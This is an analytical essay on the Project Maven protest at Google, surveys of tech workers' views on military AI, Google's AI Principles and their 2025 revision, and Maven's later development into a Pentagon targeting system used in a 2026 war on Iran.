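The number of people who might leave depends on how many object, which researchers tried to measure in three surveys in the years after Maven. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 answered. They ran the survey from March to May 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Of those asked how they felt about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and just under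 a quarter negative.

In an experiment within the same survey, each participant read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for and said whether they would work on it. Of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about one to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. The groups were tiny, with only eight people out of 19 making up the 42 per cent, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

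When asked what they would do if their employer bid for the project, 36 per cent of these people said they would express interest in joining it, 24 per cent said they would do nothing and 20 per cent said they would avoid working on it. Few said they would resign, protest publicly or speak out publicly, which were the least popular choices.

For *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from Silicon Valley, traditional defence contractors and university alumni between December 2020 and April 2021, asking how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. The Pentagon paid for the study, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, and Ryseff cited employee activism as a reason for it in the study's recruitment plan. At least a third of the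 respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Yet nearly 90 per cent of all participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. CSET later compared the two surveys and concluded that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

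Leading researchers were more hostile. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Among respondents, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up autonomous weapons. Fifty-nine per cent supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, and 9 per cent opposed it.

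The surveys disagree less than their headlines suggest. CSET asked American industry staff about Pentagon funding in general, while Zhang and colleagues asked researchers around the world, many of them academics, about autonomous weapons, which are especially controversial. Both found that people's answers depend heavily on the intended use. A more serious problem is that only 4 per cent of the people CSET contacted replied, against 17 per cent for Zhang and colleagues, and strong feelings about the military may have affected who did. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Very few of Google's employees had resigned over Maven by the time the company gave way, and it seems unlikely that a third of any company's researchers would leave, even over autonomous weapons.

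### Whether a minority is enough

Google and the Pentagon's Michael Brown both complained that the protesters did not represent the workforce, and these results support that complaint. In the CSET survey, people who felt positive about Pentagon work outnumbered those who felt negative by about three to two. If management ought to follow the majority of its staff, the protesters had a weak case.

However, employees do not need a majority to have bargaining power. In the calculation above, 60 people, fewer than one in a thousand of Google's employees, changed its decision. Their power depends on whether they are expensive to replace and whether managers believe they will leave. A quarter of AI staff is far more than enough, provided at least a small part of that quarter acts. The willing majority does not make it less expensive to lose a specialist.

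Refusing work is less effective when management can give the task to a colleague, and CSET's figures suggest that it would usually find a volunteer. Two in five were willing to work even on the battlefield headsets. A refusal delays a project only if the objectors have skills that the volunteers lack, or if they are so senior that others follow them, as seems to have happened with the nine engineers who declined to build Google's air gap.

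A small group also has to know what it is working on before it can protest. Only 17 per cent of CSET's respondents always knew who was funding their projects. An employer that tells its staff less than Google did can prevent a campaign from starting.

### Whether AI staff are still scarce

Belfield expected employees' bargaining power to change, though he did not know in which direction. Universities and online courses were training more machine-learning researchers, and if demand grew more slowly than supply, each worker would have less power. Workers would also lose power if companies moved from research to applying existing methods, which takes less skill. He also wondered whether newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences would be as ready to act together. He did not consider that AI might do some of the work.

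The bargaining position of ordinary tech workers has worsened. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 people in the United States who organise tech workers, from engineers to warehouse staff. It describes an industry where mass layoffs have reached engineers as well as customer support, and where retaliation against organisers has become more common. Foreign staff on H-1B visas, a large part of the workforce, are especially vulnerable because their right to stay depends on their employer. The interviewees were mostly committed activists, three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the study does not measure how much leverage workers lost. But layoffs put more qualified people on the market and make it riskier to give up a job, so employers have less to lose from a dispute and workers have more.

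Pay at the top of the profession went in the opposite direction. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. If replacing one researcher really cost that much, losing that researcher would cost Google more than it stood to gain from Maven in the example above. A handful of people now have more leverage than anyone had in 2018, while the thousands who might sign a petition have less.

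AI systems now do part of the work on both sides of that divide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much of the company's research its AI agents carried out. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Of the tasks researchers gave the agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may be due to researchers choosing more suitable ones.

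The most telling result for bargaining power comes from a survey of 101 people in the same study. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer still means that people who know the work firsthand think agents could make up for a large share of their team's labour. Anthropic's figures point the same way. Its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that measure.

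How easily an engineer can be replaced now depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A company can easily work around an engineer who refuses to monitor a training run, but one who refuses to write the software that serves a model to customers could still cause delays, at least until the agents improve.

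In the Maven example, agents that could cover half of a departing employee's work might cut the cost of replacing that person from $400,000 to $200,000, and Google would then have renewed the contract. However, losing an OpenAI researcher now interrupts more work than it used to, because each researcher directs agents that run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. But the agents stay with the company and a colleague can take them over, so the interruption is likely to be short unless the person who left provided something the agents cannot.

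At present, employees' bargaining power rests mostly on their judgement about what to try. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas they had sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. Senior researchers who choose the direction of the work can therefore still do a company serious harm by leaving, while most of the staff below them have less to bargain with than Google's engineers did in 2018. It is uncertain how long even the senior researchers will keep that advantage. OpenAI's researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. One of those OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

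## Google's AI Principles and their revision

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene announced that Google would not renew its Maven contract, Pichai published the **AI Principles**, the ethical rules she had promised staff in April. A dispute about one contract had led to a policy for the whole company. The principles included a promise not to build weapons, which Google withdrew in February 2025.

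### The text of June 2018

Google began with seven aims. Six were general: its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy and meet high scientific standards. The seventh committed the company to limiting harmful uses of its technology by weighing four factors: the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to do harm, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or developing custom ones.

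Pichai then listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
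3. Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Despite its place in this list, the clause on overall harm let Google approve a dangerous technology if it thought the benefits were large enough. The clause on international law excluded little that a law-abiding government would ask for. The weapons and surveillance clauses were stricter because they ruled out applications regardless of the benefits.

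Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said the company would "actively look for more ways" to help. Fortune covered the announcement under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

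### How it compared with the employees' demands

The table sets each demand in the employees' letter to Pichai beside what Google did about it.

| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | Google worked on it until March 2019, and the principles do not mention it |
| Draft a policy | Done |
| Publicise it | Done, on the company's blog |
| Enforce it | Google's own staff and executives review projects |
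| Bind contractors too | The principles cover only what Google itself designs or deploys |
| "Ever" | Google promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" |
| No warfare technology | No weapons, and nothing mainly meant to injure people; other military work continues |

Much of what a modern military buys, such as communications, logistics, planning software and the analysis of surveillance footage, helps it fight but is neither a weapon nor mainly meant to injure anyone. The employees wanted Google to stay out of all of this work, but the AI Principles allowed most of it.

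Google also omitted a promise to keep users' personal data out of military operations and support for an international ban on autonomous weapons, both of which the academics had requested in their open letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking such a ban, nevertheless welcomed the pledge and urged Google to back a treaty. Castelino (2018) reported this in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* and thought it unclear whether the principles would keep the company out of another programme like Maven.

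### Who interpreted the rules

Google interpreted the principles itself, through a three-level review system it described in December 2018. A "responsible innovation team", which included ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. A group of senior experts supplied technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. The company acknowledged that the principles were "intentionally high-level", to leave room for changes in technology and circumstances.

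Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* summarises the steps. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked at upcoming research papers and product ideas. They identified the relevant principles, estimated the possible benefits and harms, and applied earlier decisions as precedents. They then decided whether Google should pursue the application and recommended tests or changes to reduce the risk. The executive council made decisions that might affect several products. The summary includes no appeal process for employees who disagreed, and the executives with the final say were also responsible for running the business.

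Outsiders had little part in the reviews. Reviewers could consult external advisers if they thought it necessary. In March 2019 Google announced a standing external council (VentureBeat, *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges*, 2019), but disbanded it little more than a week later.

Google published annual reports on how it applied the principles. Their case studies are the most informative parts. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), for example, explains why the company had not released Imagen, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about faked images of real people, and testers found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin. The reports were less helpful on government work. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) counted more than 500 reviews that year and named government-related projects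 as one of nine areas of particular focus, but its account of the reviews did not give the number of projects Google had turned down.

Outsiders could therefore check only some of Google's promises. They could see whether it sold a facial recognition service, but not what its reviewers decided about a confidential defence contract. The Pentagon had also refused to release its own records on Google's part in Maven.

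### Two hard cases

Maven is a good test of the weapons clause's wording. Suppose software marks vehicles and people in drone footage, an analyst checks the marks, and a commander uses the result to order a strike. The software is not a weapon, so the clause covers it only if its "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or "directly facilitate" injury. Google could argue that the software's purpose is to save analysts' time, and that it does not directly facilitate injury because two people make decisions before anyone is hurt.

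Critics have a better argument based on the word "implementation". If it refers to how the customer actually uses the software, the ban covers software that a unit uses mainly to choose targets. The four factors do not settle whether the ban applies either. Google's engineers were developing detection software for the Pentagon, which made the work closer to a custom product, but they were building it with tools that anybody could download. Both readings are defensible, and the decision was up to Google, which had described Maven as non-offensive from the start.

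The other case is a defence ministry that rents ordinary cloud computing. Storage and processing power are not AI, so most of the service falls outside the principles. If the ministry also rents general AI tools, their principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and the factor about general-purpose tools counts in Google's favour. The ministry could then use those computers to run targeting software bought elsewhere. The 2018 text does not clearly forbid this. Within a year, Google's reviewers allowed something close to it when they let the company that took over the Maven work run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

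The weapons clause was therefore clearest about work that Google was unlikely to be asked to do, such as designing a missile's guidance system. It was much less clear about analysis software and hardly addressed cloud computing, the business that had drawn Google to the Pentagon.

### The return to defence work

Google returned to large defence contracts while the weapons pledge was still in force. In December 2022 it won a share, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion (The Next Web, *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). JWCC replaced JEDI, from which Google had withdrawn in 2018.

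This was not necessarily a reversal, since Google had objected to JEDI having a single supplier and JWCC had four. But outsiders could not tell whether Google was taking only the tasks its principles allowed. It also sold cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, and by 2025 its military customers included the armed forces of the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025).

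The published list of exclusions hardly changed during these years, but by 2023 Google had added the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI*, which did not mention the removed pledges. Reporters found the change by comparing versions of the page, and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old version.

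The new text, Google's *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Two of the four old exclusions remain in weaker form. Google still aims to develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also promises "appropriate human oversight" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, whereas it used to treat a conflict with them as grounds for refusing a project outright. The new text contains nothing about weapons or surveillance.

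Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks of their own. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI. Hassabis and Manyika thought democracies should win, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis told Axios that capable models were now available from many suppliers and that "Western democratic values are under threat" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and said Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks.

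The wide availability of models is a serious argument for deleting the weapons clause, because Google's refusal prevents little harm if a military can get a similar model from another company. But this argument is weakest for specially commissioned weapons work, which depends most on a company's particular skills and which the clause most clearly covered. Hassabis's examples do not explain the deletion either, because the 2018 text expressly allowed cybersecurity work and did not prevent Google from helping to defend against biological attacks. Google needed to remove the clause only if it wanted to be free to do work that the clause might forbid.

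Agence France-Presse noted in a report carried by Fortune (2025) that the change came just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests that Google wanted good relations with the new administration, though no document or insider has confirmed this.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the revision. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected that Google had broken a promise and replaced it with vague language. The commentary *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* was more sympathetic. It argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that contractors such as Anduril and Palantir had stepped in while Google stayed out of military AI.

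### Whether the principles "haven't changed"

In April 2025 Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build human-level AI. Hassabis said he had not, and that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

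Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, disputed this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argued that a promise to weigh each case as it comes is not a principle, because people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

Hassabis is right that the 2018 text already included the weighing of benefits against harms and the distinction between general-purpose tools and custom work. But the weapons and surveillance clauses excluded certain projects from that weighing. Without them, Google can consider a weapons project on its merits, which the old text did not allow. Hassabis himself co-wrote the announcement of the change, and Google (2026) later described the principles as "updated". His claim is defensible only if "our principles" means the company's general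 approach, not the specific promises it had published.

### Why the promise did not last

Google wrote the principles, interpreted them and could withdraw them, and nobody outside the company could enforce them. Such a promise lasts only while breaking it would harm the company more than keeping it. In June 2018 Google had strong reasons to keep it. Thousands of employees had just organised against a military contract, reporters were watching, and Google had little defence business to lose.

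By 2025, employees had less leverage over Google. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, says that Google responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had weakened employees further. Military AI had also become a large market, and Google's competitors were already selling to it.

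The order of events slightly complicates this explanation. Google joined JWCC in 2022 but left the weapons pledge on its website for two more years. A company that withdraws a public promise gets bad press, but it risks little by interpreting the promise loosely if nobody outside can see it doing so. The wording can therefore remain after the pressure that produced it has faded, even as the company takes on work that the original protesters would have opposed.

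DeepMind's founders had tried to get a firmer guarantee when Google bought their company in 2014. According to Hassabis, quoted in Turner's (2026) *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the acquisition agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. That promise lapsed too. A contract is normally stronger than a published principle because the other party can enforce it, but Google now owned the other party. Turner concludes that such commitments need binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

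### What the principles changed while they lasted

The best evidence that the principles affected Google's decisions concerns facial recognition. In 2018 the company's reviewers held back a general-purpose service for building facial recognition into customers' software. Google wrote in 2020 that it was the first major company to make such a decision, and Google's *AI Principles 2021 Progress Update* (2021) added that it did so "despite potential business opportunities". These are Google's own accounts, but outsiders could see that the product was not on sale, and Amazon was offering facial recognition to governments at the time. Imagen is a weaker example because the review delayed its release, but by 2023 Google had agreed on an approach for offering image generation with filters and testing.

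The evidence is thinner for defence work. Google cited the principles when it left the JEDI competition, but it would probably have lost anyway. Beatrice Nolan writes that the Maven protest made Google wary of defence projects in general. This is plausible, but it does not separate the effect of the written rules from the memory of the revolt. In March 2026, more than a year after Google dropped the weapons pledge, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what happened in 2018 (quoted in Turner).

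The review process also survived the revision. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to the fuller version of the story reprinted by UAS Vision, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about the review. Later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing", which is close to what the deleted clause had covered. Turner, who was largely critical of Google's conduct, accepted the withdrawal as a sign that its ethics review sometimes constrains the company.

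Two months later, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. A spokesperson defended the agreement by saying that Google was providing access to existing models, which went less far than building custom ones. In 2018, Google had listed the same distinction as one of four factors for its reviewers to weigh. By 2026, it was using the distinction to justify supplying a general model whose military uses it could not veto.

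## What happened to Maven after Google left

Maven kept using Google's algorithms after Google left the programme. According to Kraus, writing in Lawfare, another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. The acquired company was probably the unnamed firm that Kent Walker had mentioned to Google's staff in March 2019. When Google left, the Pentagon kept the software and was already working with other suppliers.

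### The companies that took over

Google and Palantir overlapped on Maven and did different jobs, though the usual account is that Palantir replaced Google. Democracy Now! reported in 2026 that Palantir took over the project and has run it ever since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more cautiously that Palantir stepped in soon after Google left and has remained the main industry partner. Google worked mostly on detecting objects. Kraus writes that in 2018 Cukor began working with a few organisations, including Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, on a platform to display video, other data and Maven's detections together. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the **Maven Smart System**, which filled the role of the map display that Cukor had wanted from Google and never got.

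Several companies took on work closer to Google's. Microsoft began work in 2019 under contracts worth $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 under contracts worth $20 million, to help the military identify objects in aerial footage, according to Data Center Dynamics. Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry found the contracts. Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video under the internal code name "Tron", according to a Business Insider story relayed by The Next Web (2019). Anduril, a defence start-up, had joined in 2018 with software that combines readings from many sensors. ECS Federal, the firm Google had worked through, stayed on. By March 2026, at least 32 companies were working on Maven.

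### Budgets, users and the "program of record"

Maven's published funding figures measure different things, so they do not form a single series.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $70 million | Initial funding |
| Fiscal 2020 | $221 million | Funding for the year |
| Fiscal 2021 | $250 million | Pentagon's request, which congressional negotiators accepted |
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling on Palantir's five-year contract |
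| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Raised ceiling on that contract, through 2029 |

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and it may spend less. Palantir's contract also covers only part of Maven. Albon (2024) explained in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract was meant to bring the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or for a particular function.

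The number of users is better evidence of growth. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to authorised staff at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

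Sources give either 2023 or 2026 as the year Maven became a "program of record", a Pentagon programme with its own budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan. Both dates can be right because they refer to different parts of Maven. Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing the original project between its AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. The agency's share, called Maven, became a program of record in November 2023. Palantir's Maven Smart System had not yet become one when Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials on 9 March 2026 to make it one by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

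When DefenseScoop asked how the two changes differed, the agency passed the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer. Neither Harper in September nor Vincent in October reported that the second change was complete. Its purpose is clearer. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that the designation put Palantir's system in "as permanent a position as a program can get" at the Pentagon.

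### From image detector to targeting system

The 2017 software marked objects in drone video, and analysts did the rest. The Maven Smart System still uses such detections, along with many other kinds of data. In Iran it also collected radar signals, satellite imagery and electronic communications, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By 2024, the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

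The later system also covers more of the six steps in a strike: identify a possible target, locate it, check that it is lawful to attack, rank it against others, assign it to a unit, and fire. The early detector helped with the first step. By 2024 Maven could perform four of the six. Yellow boxes on the operator's screen mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. The operator approves or rejects each target and ranks the approved ones. The software then works out which unit is best placed to attack and suggests a route and a munition. The operator can send the decision directly to a weapons system.

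Starting in late 2024, the Pentagon added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Maven. Unlike an image detector, these models can summarise intelligence reports and help rank targets.

Maven is still decision support, since a person approves the strike. Previously, the platform produced targets for people to review. One former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that its new status could lead commanders to run targeting directly from the platform, which the official called "a big deal". Google described its work in 2018 as "non-offensive", but that description does not fit the present system, and the employees who worried about what Maven would become were right.

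### Speed and the war on Iran

In 2020 the US Army tested Maven in a live-fire exercise. AI found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target, and a rocket launcher hit it. The process took 743 minutes. By 2024 the Army had cut that to under a minute, and a team of about 20 people could work as efficiently as the roughly 2,000 who had done the job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Manson writes that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. She had earlier reported one targeting officer's estimate that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

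These figures all describe capacity, but the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides figures for actual strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped the American military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, a small fraction of the 5,000 that Manson reports.

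Stanley's figure does not separate the targets the software proposed from those planners had already chosen. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that number may count all the targets struck that day, whether or not Claude suggested them.

More targets did not bring a quick victory. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. He added that operators had very little time to check whether each target was legitimate.

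### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 26 November.

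Press accounts agree that the mistake began with old information. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval site. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry also blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

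AI's part is less certain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said the fault lay with people. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack that day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

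These accounts are compatible. People failed to update a record, the software passed the error on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. It remains unknown how closely anyone examined the recommendation, whether a language model contributed to it, and whether planners working at the older, slower pace would have caught the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI can speed up such errors.

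Central Command has since tightened its procedures. It is also using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### The replaceability argument

A common objection to refusing military work is that somebody else will do it, so refusing changes only who gets paid. Maven's growth is the standard evidence for this objection. Applied to a company, the argument has four premises.

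1. Another supplier will do the work.
2. It will do the work as well.
3. It will do the work as soon.
4. It will take no more care than the company that refused.

If all four are true, refusal does nothing to restrain the technology, though a company may still have moral reasons not to take part. If any is false, refusal changes something, possibly for the worse.

Other companies did the work on Maven after Google left. Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Anduril all joined or stayed, and the programme also continued after Apple stopped one company's work on it in 2020. The Pentagon replaced another supplier in 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic and ordered the company's models removed. Palantir's technology chief said that Maven then used models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as models that anyone can download.

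But suppliers can become harder to replace as a system matures. Poulson reports in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that the Pentagon has certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of the Maven Smart System. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, which uses xAI's Grok model in Maven for targeting and other tasks, told a court that Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model". The government was asking the judge to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI's data centre. Officials had a reason to exaggerate in both cases, because calling a supplier unique helps to justify buying without competition or to protect the supplier in court. Still, Palantir's software now connects data and units across every combatant command, so a refusal by its engineers would be much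 harder to work around than Google's was in 2018, when Maven was a set of separate experiments.

The evidence is mixed on whether other contractors did the work as well as Google would have. Palantir delivered a platform that Google never built, but object detection remained weak for years. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Cukor had considered Google the best in the world at this work, so its engineers might have done better, but this can't be tested. A worse detector is also not clearly a benefit of refusal, because commanders may use it anyway and make more mistakes, rather than use it less.

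The claim that other companies would do the work just as soon was very nearly true for detection. Another company took over Google's algorithms when the contract ended in 2019, and Microsoft started work the same year. The map display is the part that Google's departure most likely delayed. Google had pitched something similar, and with its experience of online maps it might have finished before Palantir. But Palantir was already working on its prototype in 2018, so Google's departure probably delayed the Pentagon by a year at most. Maven took longer to become fast enough for large operations because the military needed years of exercises to connect its data and train its units.

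There is no sign that Google's successors were more careful than Google would have been. Some critics of the protest worry that refusal hands the work to companies with fewer scruples. Minab does not settle whether they are right. The military kept the faulty records, and the absence of civilian-harm specialists had nothing to do with its suppliers, but a supplier might have built in a warning that a record was years old. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. A company that insisted on such features could have made a difference by staying, if the Pentagon had let it add them. Google gave little indication in 2018 that it would have insisted, since its executives were assuring employees that the work was harmless.

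### What the refusal may have achieved

Supporters of refusal can answer that it has effects even when a replacement is available, and that it may, for example, raise the Pentagon's costs. Microsoft's and Amazon's contracts were together worth $50 million, against about $15 million for Google's share, but they covered different periods and perhaps more work, so this does not show that the Pentagon paid more for the same thing. Google's exit may have raised costs later by removing a possible rival to Palantir. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Palantir's system the military's main command platform could lock the Pentagon in for a decade. If Google's exit did remove a rival, the protest helped a company that was more willing to do the work, contrary to what the employees wanted.

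The protest may also have created a public norm against building military AI. The best evidence is Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, but Google dropped it in 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft took Maven contracts within two years of the protest. The norm restrained Google for a time but did not spread to its main competitors.

The protest may also have influenced the Pentagon's rules. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles, under which the military's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Among other things, staff must use appropriate judgement and be able to audit a system's data and methods and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed the principles after 15 months of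 consultation.

The board made its proposal in October 2019, so the consultation must have begun around July 2018, within weeks of Google's decision not to renew. The Pentagon also had a motive, because it wanted technology companies to keep working with it. But it was quickly expanding its use of AI and had adopted a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, so it might well have written such principles without the protest. The protest probably made them more urgent, though the evidence for this is only timing and motive.

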